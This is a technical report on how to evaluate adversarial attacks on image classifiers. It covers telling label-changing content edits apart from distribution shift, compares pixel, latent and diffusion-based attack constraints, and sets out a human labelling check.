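# Telling content changes from distribution shift in adversarial tests of image classifiers

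## What an evaluator has to tell apart

An image classifier is a computer program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "wolf". Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. In an adversarial test, somebody deliberately alters the pictures to see whether the classifier mislabels them. Early adversarial tests on neural networks changed pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Many tests now repaint objects, replace backgrounds or generate whole pictures, and a wrong answer after such a large change can mean several different things.

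An evaluator takes a photograph of a husky on a lawn and replaces the lawn with snow. The classifier labelled the original a husky, but it labels the altered version a wolf. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a study of how people come to trust or distrust a classifier, describes one that was deliberately trained to associate snow with wolves. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. The researchers already knew why it misclassified a husky, because they had built in the fault and hadn't altered the photograph. An evaluator with an altered photograph and somebody else's classifier doesn't know the cause, and has three questions to answer.

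When a classifier gets an edited image wrong, the error rate goes up by the same amount whatever the reason, so an evaluator has to answer three separate questions. Suppose an editing tool adds snow to a photograph of a dog. The first question is label fit, or whether the original label is still right. The tool may have reshaped the dog's muzzle so that a person would hesitate too. The second is departure, or whether the image is still of the kind the classifier was built for. The snow may end in a hard edge around the paws, with light from the wrong side, unlike anything in the training photographs. The third is cause, or which change led to the error. It could be the snow, the hard edge, or the blur from saving the file again at lower quality.

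### The basic terms

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broad definition of an adversarial example, as an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states the narrower definition as two conditions on a perturbation δ, a set of small numbers added to the pixel values of an image x. The classifier's top answer for x + δ must be wrong, and the size of δ must not exceed a limit ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures, a common limit is 8/255 of the full range for each colour value.

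A valid adversarial example is an altered image that the classifier gets wrong although the original label still fits. A limit on the size of pixel changes is meant to keep the label correct, since a photo of a husky still shows a husky after slight pixel changes. An unrestricted attack has no such limit, so someone has to check the label separately.

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack, but not all papers compute it this way. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the percentage of misclassified images, and *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) divides by all images. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and an attack turns 300 of those into errors while the 200 it already got wrong stay wrong. The attack success rate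 is 300/800, or 37.5%, but 50% of all images are now misclassified. Twenty of those 50 percentage points come from errors the classifier made before the attack. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for changing nothing and waiting for an error that the classifier would have made anyway.

An evaluator who calls an image unusual has to name the reference distribution it is being compared with, such as the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A pencil sketch of a husky is unusual among photographs but ordinary in a collection of sketches. A distribution shift occurs when the test images come from a different distribution from the reference.

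A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and most combinations of values look like television static. Researchers therefore assume that real pictures lie on or near a thin, curved set, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how thin it is by taking the variance λ of a collection of images along each of its main directions and computing (Σλ)²/Σλ². This figure equals 1 if all the variation runs along one direction and 150,528 if it spreads evenly over all of them. For natural images of a single concept, it was roughly 20. They then generated images that a standard classifier assigned to one class, starting each from random noise and adjusting it until the classifier's confidence was high. For this collection, the figure was more than 130,000. The classifier therefore gives high confidence to a vast range of images that nobody would take for that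 class or for a photograph of anything. Errors on such images are easy to find, but they are little evidence of how the classifier handles photographs.

Papers start from opposite premises about whether adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack as a search for an image outside the manifold. Chen and colleagues instead treat the image generator Stable Diffusion as a map of the manifold and search along it for images that the classifier gets wrong. Neither premise establishes where a particular image lies, so an evaluator has to measure its position. The manifold also differs from the reference distribution. A genuine photograph of a husky in a hotel lobby lies on the manifold of photographs even if the reference set has no such scene.

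### What papers mean by "content"

"Content" is the most confusing of these terms. Some papers use it to mean what the attacker changes. Shamsabadi and colleagues call ColorFool, which recolours parts of a photograph, a content-based attack. Chen and colleagues count shape, texture and colour as content, and their attack alters all three while "ensuring semantic consistency", so the original label should still apply.

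Gilmer and colleagues use "content" to mean what the attacker must leave unchanged. A content-preserving change to a picture of a particular person may be large and obvious, as long as the picture still clearly shows that person. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) uses the term the same way. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) formally defines content as the part that an image always shares with its altered copies, and style as the part that may vary. Repainting the wall behind someone is therefore a content-based attack for some authors, a content-preserving perturbation for others, and a change of style for still others.

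Other papers take a change of meaning to mean a change that alters the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study "minimal semantic changes" that give an image a new true label while the model's answer stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

The workable convention is to use "content change" for any change in what the picture shows (object, background, colour, pose, weather), whether or not the correct label changes too. A label-changing edit is then a content change that makes the original label wrong. Whether an edit changes the label depends on the list of labels. Painting a red car blue, for example, makes the label "red car" wrong but leaves "car" correct.

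### Content change and departure are independent

An attack may or may not change an image's content, and the resulting image may lie inside or outside the reference distribution. That gives four cases, shown here for the husky on its lawn, with ImageNet validation photographs as the reference distribution.

| | Inside the reference distribution | Outside the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|
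| Content unchanged | The photograph moved sideways by one pixel | The photograph under heavy random noise, with dog and lawn still plain to see |
| Content changed | A wall behind the dog in another ordinary wall colour | The dog pasted onto a coral reef |

The two properties are independent, so an evaluator cannot infer one from the other. Replacing the husky with an untouched ImageNet photograph of a pineapple changes the content completely but involves no departure. Noise can cause a departure without changing the content. Tramèr and colleagues made two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in the other they added random noise of the same total size in pixel values. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch, so pixel distance cannot sort images into the rows of the table. Label fit is also independent of departure because,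 as they note, people can agree on the label of an image that would never occur in the data.

ColorFool is meant to produce images in the lower left cell. It divides a photograph into regions, leaves people unchanged, keeps sky, plants and water within natural colour ranges, and lets walls or curtains take any colour. It tries random colours, starting with mild ones, until the classifier makes a mistake. Although it is designed to keep colours natural-looking, that doesn't prove the images stay within the distribution. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that human raters detected all six unrestricted attacks it tested, three of which were colour attacks.

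The best current evidence for the lower right cell comes from *How Far Is Too Far?* by Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026). They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. Each background received objects from classes ranging from closely related to remote. Although the objects kept their labels, accuracy fell in all 35 models tested, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the best-matched to the worst-matched pairs.

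Accuracy declined gradually in that experiment, so the table's "inside" and "outside" are better read as the ends of a scale. The scale also depends on how distance is measured. Accuracy fell steadily when Bersch and colleagues measured the distance between object and background by how classifiers themselves arrange the classes, but the curves had a different shape when they took distances from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. They also warn against attributing the whole gap between original photographs and composites to the mismatch, because scaling and pasting may also lower accuracy.

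*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) contains the published scheme closest to this table. Its two axes are semantic shift, where new categories appear, and covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but other features of the images change. Both are kinds of distribution shift, so the scheme has no separate place for a content change that stays inside the distribution, such as the repainted wall. The noisy husky from the table's top row and the husky on the reef from the bottom row would both count as covariate shift under that scheme.

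### What the attacker's rules settle in advance

An evaluator can do part of the work before anyone alters an image by setting a constraint, a rule for which altered images an attack may produce. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five such constraints, which differ in who picks the starting image and in what must be true of the result.

| Rule | Starting image | Requirement on the result | Question settled in advance |
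|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data | A person cannot detect any change | Label fit; departure, as far as the eye can judge |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data | It clearly still shows the same thing, such as the same person | Label fit |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice, or none | It looks to a person like a real input | Departure, as far as the eye can judge |
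| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | It contains a required content, such as a cat | Label fit |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice, or none | None | None |

The rules come from considering real attackers. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match needs a content-preserving perturbation, one that gets past copy-detection software but still lets viewers follow the fight. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a filmed television screen. People banned from a building who want to pass its face-recognition cameras, with guards nearby, need a non-suspicious input, so any disguise will do if it looks like an ordinary face. A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image makes a content-constrained input from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues could find no compelling real case for the indistinguishable perturbation, although it most closely matches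 the rules that most papers on defences assumed.

A content rule determines whether the label fits the image only if the label names the content that the attacker must keep. A non-suspicious input may have no original label, so someone has to supply one. No rule determines the cause of the classifier's error. If the attacker builds an image from scratch, there is no original image to compare it with, and the evaluator has to construct a comparison.

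A single rule can preserve an image's label and still allow a large distribution shift, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks with small pixel changes. They altered only the background, leaving every pixel in or near the strokes untouched. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy was 0%. The training digits had nothing like these cluttered backgrounds, so the result reflects both a weakness of the classifier and a large departure from its training data.

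### A working definition

For altered photographs, the most careful definition available is the one Fazlija and colleagues give for an unrestricted adversarial example. It starts from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. An altered version x′ then has to meet three conditions:

1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label.
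3. People's average rating of how modified the image looks differs by no more than a set tolerance, Δ, between altered images and originals from the source distribution.

The starting assumptions are that the classifier labels x correctly and that x has only one correct label. If the classifier already had x wrong, an attacker could claim success without changing the image. If x had two correct labels, the attacker could claim success by moving the classifier from one to the other. For example, a photo of a dog on a sofa has two correct labels if the list includes both "dog" and "sofa".

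Fazlija and colleagues tie the third condition to the source distribution, another name for the reference distribution, and reject photorealism as the standard. Many ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution. An altered image with the same flaws matches its source, while a studio-quality version might not. The condition also applies to drawings and computer-game scenes. It does not cover images generated from scratch, which have no starting image x. It does cover attacks that limit changes to a latent code, the compact vector from which a generator produces an image.

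The first two conditions describe a valid adversarial example, and the third adds that people see no departure. This third condition guarantees less than it may seem to. Faint noise can pass human inspection and still take an image off the data manifold, and a seamless picture of the husky in a hotel lobby may look unmodified even though the reference set has no such scene. The definition also doesn't cover the cause of the error, so an image can meet all three conditions whether the snow or the file compression caused it.

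### Why the remedies differ

If the one-pixel shift produces an error, the classifier has failed on the kind of image it was trained to classify, and the usual remedy is to train it on shifted or attacked copies with the original labels. But a defence against harmless changes can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter, as happened with a digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined. It had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change its correct answer. Within that same limit, they made edits that turned digits into other digits. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60% of the edits from an automated method and on 12% of those made by hand.

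A developer can handle the noisy husky by training the classifier on noise or by treating the image before it reaches the classifier. Wang, Chen and colleagues take the second approach, rebuilding suspicious images that lie close to the manifold and rejecting those far from it. But rejecting a noisy husky leaves the user without an answer, even though the image still shows a husky. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for this reason that a detector should flag new categories and accept familiar ones whose appearance has changed.

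When the repainted wall or snow in an otherwise ordinary photograph causes an error, the classifier is relying on something that should not affect the label. The fix is to change the training pictures, since a noise filter won't help. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) found that for 87.5% of the objects tested, some background made the classifier name the background's class. Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 percentage points but lowered it somewhat on the originals. The images were cut-and-paste composites, so they fit the "inside" column only roughly, but the remedy addresses the reliance on background either way. If the edit has changed the correct label, the test needs correcting instead.

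An evaluator first has to decide whether the classifier will meet scenes like the husky on the coral reef in use. If so, they belong in its training data and in the reference distribution; if not, flagging them may be enough. Some of these errors may be fixable without new data. In one model that processes an image patch by patch, Bersch and colleagues found cases where the final answer was wrong even though many patches pointed to the right object. Using the patches to re-rank the answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, though on the same images they had used to study the failure.

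An error rate also misses a failure outside the reference distribution. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered small photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while optimising them to keep the classifier's original answer. The classifier kept that answer every time, with nearly full confidence, so it made no errors when scored against the original labels. A second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the classifier. Adversarial training did not help, and detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence caught none of the images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal images caught all of them, until Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

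## Choosing what the attack may change

A person can judge whether a picture still clearly shows the same thing, but an attack program can't compute that judgement. It has to use a rule it can compute, such as a limit on how far pixel values may move, and the choice of rule determines much of the result. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that changing each pixel by at most a tenth of its range could turn no more than 5.8% of the digits into errors. They dropped the pixel limit and generated new digits from scratch, keeping only those that the classifier misread. People read 88.8% of these as the intended digit. The first percentage is a share of existing digits and the second is a share of those found by a search, so they aren't directly comparable,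 but they give very different impressions of the same classifier.

*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) puts such rules into one form. For an image x with label y, let S(x) be the set of altered images that the rule permits. The attack searches S(x) for the image that maximizes the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. Ideally, S(x) would contain exactly the images that people treat as equivalent to x. In practice, the formulas that define S(x) include some images that people would label differently and exclude others that they would label the same, and these errors differ between kinds of formula.

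### Limits on pixel values

The oldest kind of constraint limits the size of the perturbation δ:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent, computes whether raising or lowering each value increases the loss, changes the value slightly in that direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats these steps, often 20 to 100 times.

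Anyone who has both images can subtract one from the other to confirm that the attack stayed within ε. Staying within ε doesn't guarantee that the label still fits, because that depends on how much the classes differ. Edits by Tramèr and colleagues showed that a limit of 0.4 per pixel is too loose for handwritten digits.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a picture's meaning has changed. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. An attack limited to ε = 8/255 may change each value by up to about 0.031. If it changes every value by that much, the L2 distance from the original is 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12.2. Recolouring a cushion that fills a tenth of the picture might shift about 15,053 values by 0.5 each, which gives an L2 distance of 0.5 × √15,053, or about 61. That is about five times as far, and each shift is about sixteen times the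 permitted 8/255. The limit therefore excludes the recoloured picture but not the noisy one, although the recoloured picture could be an ordinary photograph with the same label.

An L2 limit can also allow an edit that changes what the image shows. With a limit of 12.2, an attack can shift every value in a patch of 14 by 14 pixels by 0.5, a distance of about 12.1, which is enough to turn a small traffic light from red to green. The L∞ limit of 8/255 would rule out this edit, so an evaluator needs to know which norm the attack used as well as the size of the limit.

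A pixel limit doesn't keep an image close to the reference distribution either. Chen and colleagues object that the noise from pixel-limited attacks differs from the noise in real photographs, so the results don't resemble the hard cases that occur in real use. In *ScoreAdv*, Huang and Tang (2025) similarly object that people can notice a perturbation with a small L∞ size more easily than a larger but coherent change to the scene.

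Perceptual distances are meant to fix this by comparing the features a trained network extracts from two images instead of comparing their pixels. A common one is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares features at several layers, with weights fitted to people's judgements of which patches look alike. A lower score means the images are more alike. An attack can limit LPIPS instead of ‖δ‖, and LPIPS would treat a slight shift of the whole picture more leniently than the L2 norm does. But similarity is still a poor guide to the label, since a slightly reshaped muzzle may score as a small change and a repainted sofa as a large one. Because the score comes from a neural network, an attack optimized against it may also find images that score as close but don't look close.

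Many papers report a perceptual distance without enforcing one. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, compares attacks by their LPIPS scores and memory use. An average score can be low even when some images have changed a great deal.

### Limits on a latent code

A generator can make changes that a pixel limit rules out, such as turning a head or moving the light. The attack first finds a latent code z from which the generator's decoder, dec, reproduces the original image. It then moves the code by ζ instead of moving the pixels:

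maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

The result is always something the generator can produce, and its code is always near the original's, but neither fact guarantees that the label stays the same. Suppose one number in the code controls the length of a dog's muzzle, and people switch from "husky" to "wolf" when it passes 0.30. A step of 0.06 changes the label of a dog at 0.25, while a dog at −1.5 is still a husky after a step of 1.5. No single limit η on the step suits both dogs, because one small enough to preserve the first dog's label makes the test trivial for the second.

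Real codes have thousands of numbers, and the decoder's output changes far more along some directions than others. A step of the same length might dim the light slightly in one direction and replace the animal in another. η therefore also has no natural unit, so two papers that use the same η with different generators permit different changes. A pixel limit of 8/255, by contrast, means the same thing for every picture and laboratory.

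Closeness in the code doesn't guarantee realism, because generators make mistakes and the attack searches for whatever raises the loss. If a smeared paw or an impossible shadow fools the classifier more easily than a well-drawn change of pose, the search will favor the flawed image. A generator that produces realistic pictures from 99% of random codes may therefore do much worse on the codes that an attack selects. Each selected image should be tested before it is called on-manifold.

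The decoder rarely reproduces the original photograph exactly, so dec(z) may lack a whisker or have softer fur even before the attack starts. An error on dec(z + ζ) could then come from the reconstruction or from the perturbation ζ, and you can't tell which by comparing dec(z + ζ) only with the photograph.

### Learning the permitted changes from examples

Wong and Kolter address the missing unit by fitting the latent region to examples of real changes. They collect pairs, each with an original image x and an altered version x̃, such as one scene under two lamps. They then train a generator g that takes the original and a code and produces an altered image. The permitted set is

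S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

so an attacker may choose any code within a distance ε of the centre. The generator in their experiments is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to squeeze the difference between two images into a short code and to rebuild the altered image from it.

They judge a learned set S(x) by two criteria. The necessary subset criterion requires that, for each observed pair, some image in S(x) lies within a small distance of the real x̃. The sufficient likelihood criterion requires that codes drawn at random from the permitted region give the real x̃ at least a specified probability on average. They prove that good training pushes the set toward meeting both criteria, but note that practical networks may not reach the theoretical limits.

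Both criteria measure whether the set covers the changes that somebody observed, not whether every image in it keeps its label. A set of every possible image would satisfy the necessary subset criterion perfectly, since it would include the real x̃. The sufficient likelihood criterion would penalise so loose a set for spreading its probability too thinly. But that criterion concerns average draws, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. If one image in a million no longer shows the object, the average barely changes, even though that is the kind of image an attacker searches for.

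The way people collect the pairs protects the label. In the lighting experiment, the training data covered about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, so only the light differed within a pair. A learned set keeps this protection near the observed images but not in the gaps between them. For small CIFAR-10 pictures, Wong and Kolter trained on 12 corruptions at their highest severity, including blur and weather effects. The resulting set could blend smoothly from fog through blur to pixelation. The object may stay recognisable in such a blend, even though a camera may never have produced an image like it. If clean CIFAR-10 pictures are the reference distribution, even the training pairs are a large shift.

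Their results also show how much the radius matters. They set ε to 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes for real corruptions. This is better than choosing an arbitrary η, because each radius corresponds to a share of the changes observed. A classifier trained against attacks from the learned set got 72.1% of images right under attack at the smallest radius and 55.6% at the largest. One trained on the corrupted pictures without attacks got 42.4% and 17.8% at the same radii. When the corrupted pictures were not attacked, the two classifiers were much closer, at 90.3% and 87.7%. Any of these figures could be the basis for a claim that a classifier is "robust to common corruptions".

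### Generated images and named attributes

An attack that generates images from scratch has no original to stay close to. Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image that people and the classifier label differently. To find some, they trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their generator also takes a class as input, so they could set the class to 3 and search the latent codes for an image of a 3 that the classifier misread.

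The search minimised three quantities together:

- the first fell as the classifier under attack became more confident in a wrong answer;
- the second kept the code near a random starting point, so that the search didn't return the same picture every time;
- the third fell as a second classifier, trained along with the generator, became more confident that the picture showed the requested class.

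The third quantity stands in for a human judgement of the label. Song and colleagues hoped that the second classifier would make different mistakes from the first. If the two share a weakness, an image can meet the conditions set for both without showing a 3, so the researchers also had five workers label each image. Workers could answer that it showed no digit, and the majority vote determined the label.

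Without the human vote, the attack would have scored 100%, because the classifier with the 5.8% guarantee labeled none of the 1,000 pictures generated for each digit as that digit. The vote lowered the score to 88.8% overall, and to 57.3% for pictures meant to show a 1. More than two in five of those were out-of-class images, pictures that don't show the class they were meant to show. They were failures of the generator, so counting them against the classifier would have been a mistake.

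The vote on labels did not settle whether the generated digits departed from the distribution of real ones. When Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit paired with a real one, they picked out the generated digit 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues attribute the success of both pixel-limited and unrestricted attacks to covariate shift.

Generating images also changes what an attack success rate means, because there are no originals that the classifier got right. Song and colleagues report how many of the images the classifier gets wrong are accepted by people as the intended class, as a share of those images. Later papers often report the share of all generated images that the classifier gets wrong, but they treat the intended class as the truth, so their rates may not use any human labels.

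*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker less freedom. The attacker could alter only particular attributes of an existing face, using a generator with an adjustable setting for each attribute, and searched for settings that fooled a face classifier. Such a rule makes the intended change explicit, which helps an evaluator look for the cause of an error. But a control may change more than the attribute it is named for. A control for glasses, for example, may also age the face if glasses and older faces went together in the generator's training pictures. Some attributes also bear on the label, as facial hair does if the classifier sorts faces into "bearded" and "clean-shaven".

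### Attacks built on diffusion models

Most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A text prompt or class name steers the process. The pictures are far better than those from 2018, but researchers still largely assume that they match their labels and look realistic.

The Adversarial Content Attack of Chen and colleagues applies a latent limit to Stable Diffusion. It has a captioning program describe the photograph, runs the diffusion model backwards to find starting noise that would reproduce the photograph, shifts that noise to fool the classifier, and runs the model forwards again. No value in the noise may shift by more than a limit κ. The formula also requires that the result "is natural", but the method doesn't measure this. Chen and colleagues assume that the content stays consistent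 when the shift is extremely small. They also add a term to the loss, with a weight of 0.1, that favours staying near the original picture, but unlike a limit, this term can be outweighed by the attack.

Their approximation gives a reason to doubt the assumption. To save memory, they treat the effect of the starting noise on the finished latent code as a constant multiplier of about 14.58, so a shift of 0.01 at the start becomes about 0.15 at the end. In the full model, the effect varies with the picture and the direction of the shift.

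Four of the researchers behind that attack later reported the problem in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They write that even slight changes to the code can cause "severe semantic drift", and their example pictures lose their likeness to the original under random noise as well as under an attack. They also found that likeness and attack success conflict. A program that optimizes for both can raise its success simply by letting the picture drift. Comparing the success of two attacks therefore means little unless both have drifted by the same amount.

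Jiang and colleagues first train a small set of extra weights on the photograph, so that the diffusion model tends to reproduce it even from disturbed noise. They then search for noise that fools the classifier. The training makes drift less likely, but it rewards likeness to the photograph as a whole, and the label may depend on a small part of it.

Pan and colleagues let the attack change only the low frequencies of the code, which vary slowly across the picture, and not the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. This should remove much of the speckle that gives other attacks away, which is one visible sign of distribution shift. They choose the low frequencies because these carry the overall structure and the shapes of objects, but shape often decides the label, so whether the label still fits needs a separate check.

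Huang and Tang generate a picture of a requested class while steering it toward a chosen wrong answer. They count an attack as successful when the classifier gives that wrong answer, whatever the picture shows, so the requested class serves as the true label. The method can also copy regions from a reference photograph to keep the result recognisable. It selects them with a map of the regions that most support the right answer in the classifier under attack, which may not be the regions that matter to people. If that classifier recognises huskies by the grass around them, the method will tend to preserve the grass and leave the dog free to change.

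### NatADiff and the wrong class

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) aims to generate images like the ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. Such photographs often contain something associated with the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier mistakes a school bus beside snowbanks for a snowplough. An attack that could produce scenes like this on demand would help evaluators see which cues a classifier relies on.

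At each step of ordinary class guidance, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the class name and once without. The difference between the two predictions, v, points toward pictures of the true class y. Earlier attacks added a second direction, the one that most raises the classifier's probability for a wrong class ỹ. Collins and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough.

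One problem is that an ordinary classifier reacts to faint pixel patterns. The diffusion model pulls the picture toward a realistic image of y while the classifier pulls it toward ỹ, and the easiest way to meet both goals is a normal picture of y with an invisible perturbation on top. The attack looks unrestricted but in effect produces a pixel-limited example. To prevent this, Collins and colleagues average the classifier's response over rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the picture, which cancels much of the faint pattern's effect.

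The other reason appeared when guidance with the averaged response still failed to produce the kind of picture they wanted. Their explanation is that the nearest realistic picture of y that the classifier labels ỹ may be far from where the process started, so the classifier's influence pulls the picture off the data manifold before it gets there. A small trial with a large classifier, ViT-H, is consistent with this. Raising the guidance strength tenfold increased the success rate on 50 pictures from 30% to 86%. It also lowered the inception score, which measures how confidently another network classifies the pictures and how varied its labels are, from 3.9 to 2.9.

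The remedy is to bring in features of the wrong class deliberately. The model makes a further prediction from a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger", and the method mixes the two directions:

(1 − μ) · ω · v(true class) + μ · ρ · v(both classes)

The method also adds the classifier's influence. In the experiments, the weights ω and ρ are both 7.5, and μ sets the mixture. The chosen μ of 0.2 gives the true class alone a weight of 6 and the two classes together a weight of 1.5. During part of the process, the method also adds back some of the noise and removes it again several times, to help the picture recover from bad steps.

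NatADiff can also fool classifiers that were not used to guide it. When ResNet-50 supplied the guidance and the target was a random wrong class, the success rate was 96.9% on ResNet-50 and averaged 56.8% over nine classifiers. In the same comparison, the Adversarial Content Attack averaged 52.9% and projected gradient descent 17.6%. NatADiff's average rose to 68.2% when the target was the class whose name was closest in meaning.

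But mixing in the wrong class puts the label in doubt. The argument for doing it is that context can suggest a class, as snowbanks suggest a snowplough, but the prompt names the snowplough itself. If a picture shows both a tiger and a roll of toilet paper, a classifier that answers "toilet paper" is correct. At high values of μ, Collins and colleagues found that some pictures showed both objects, while in others the wrong class had entirely replaced the right one. The value of μ at which this began varied between pairs of classes.

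As μ rose from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate went from 52.1% to 69.5%, and the inception score improved from 26.1 to 32.0. A standard measure of distance from the ImageNet validation photographs also improved. An evaluator who chose μ by these automatic scores would take the largest value tested, where the labels are least reliable. Collins and colleagues instead chose 0.2 after looking through the pictures, and at that value the mixing accounts for only 4.7 points of the average success rate.

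They also showed 60 randomly chosen pictures to 22 people and asked whether each contained the true class (91% of answers), the wrong class (7%) or neither (2%). This is good evidence that most of the pictures still show what they should, and few papers on such attacks offer as much. But it has gaps in the most doubtful cases. The reported answers have no category for "both", so a picture with a tiger and toilet paper could count as a success. The study also covered only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000. It left out the hard ones, such as similar breeds of dog, which an attack aimed at the closest name is likely to confuse.

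Even a 9% rate of out-of-class images can distort a comparison. ViT-H misclassified 36.8% of the images when ResNet-50 guided the attack toward random classes. If 9% of all the images didn't show the true class, and ViT-H rejected the intended label for each of them, valid errors would make up 27.8% of the images, and about a quarter of the attack's apparent successes would not count.

Comparing NatADiff's error rates with the clean error rate of 5.7% also needs care, because the clean rate comes from photographs and NatADiff's pictures are generated. Pictures made with the earlier, plain form of guidance supposedly differ from unattacked ones only by an invisible perturbation, yet the eight classifiers that hadn't guided the attack got between 25.8% and 35.0% of them wrong. When projected gradient descent added invisible perturbations to photographs, the same classifiers' error rates rose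 by at most 4.2 points. Most of the errors on plain guidance's pictures therefore probably came from the generation, not the attack. NatADiff raised the eight error rates by 11 to 25 points over plain guidance, whereas the rise over photographs appears to be 26 to 54 points.

In one setting, where ViT-H supplied the guidance and the wrong class was random, the method failed to stay near the manifold. The pictures had visible defects, which Collins and colleagues say inflated the success rate. This setting had the worst inception score and the highest average success rate (73.2%) of their main ImageNet experiments.

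### What each constraint leaves to check

An evaluator can use any of these constraints, provided that the checks it leaves open come afterwards.

| Constraint | What the rule fixes | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit | The size of the change to the pixel values | Whether ε is too small to change any label on the list; whether the noise occurs in the reference images |
| Perceptual distance | Likeness to the original, as a trained network scores it | Whether the label fits; whether people also see the images as alike |
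| Latent limit | The distance between two codes for one generator | Whether the label fits each image; realism; errors already present before the code moves |
| Learned perturbation set | A region of codes fitted to observed changes | Labels and realism of images between the observed ones; whether the reference distribution includes such changes |
| Named attributes | Which setting the attacker controls | Whether other properties changed with it; whether the label depends on the attribute |
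| Generation from scratch | The class requested from the generator | Whether the image shows that class; realism; the error rate on unattacked images from the same generator |
| Guidance with features of the wrong class | The true class in the prompt and the share of the mixture | Whether one label, both or neither fits; realism; the error rate on unattacked images from the same generator |

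## Checking that the original label still fits

None of these constraints guarantees that an altered picture still shows what its label names. In this report, an altered image is invalid if its original label no longer fits. Finding invalid images requires people to check them, or a method that reliably predicts how people would judge them.

### Asking people

The check is a small labelling study:

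1. Draw attacked images at random, both from those the classifier got wrong and from those it got right.
2. Mix in about as many unaltered images from the same source. Don't show anyone both versions of a picture.
3. Ask which label fits, without revealing the original label, the classifier's answer or the attack. Offer "none" and "more than one" as answers.
4. Collect several answers per image, and decide beforehand what share of them must agree.
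5. Compare the majority label with the original, for the attacked and the unaltered images separately.

The test needs unaltered images as a baseline because people make mistakes and some original labels are wrong. If people reject the original label on 4% of the unaltered images and 10% of the attacked ones, the attack accounts for only about 6 percentage points. The baseline has to come from the same session because people's judgements of unaltered images can depend on what else they see. Fazlija and colleagues had people rate pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Unaltered photographs from the same collection averaged 1.03 when shown alongside garish recolourings but 0.59 alongside a subtler attack.

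Without a "none" option, someone who sees only noise has to guess, and with ten labels one guess in ten will be right. A "more than one" option covers pictures such as a tiger with a roll of toilet paper.

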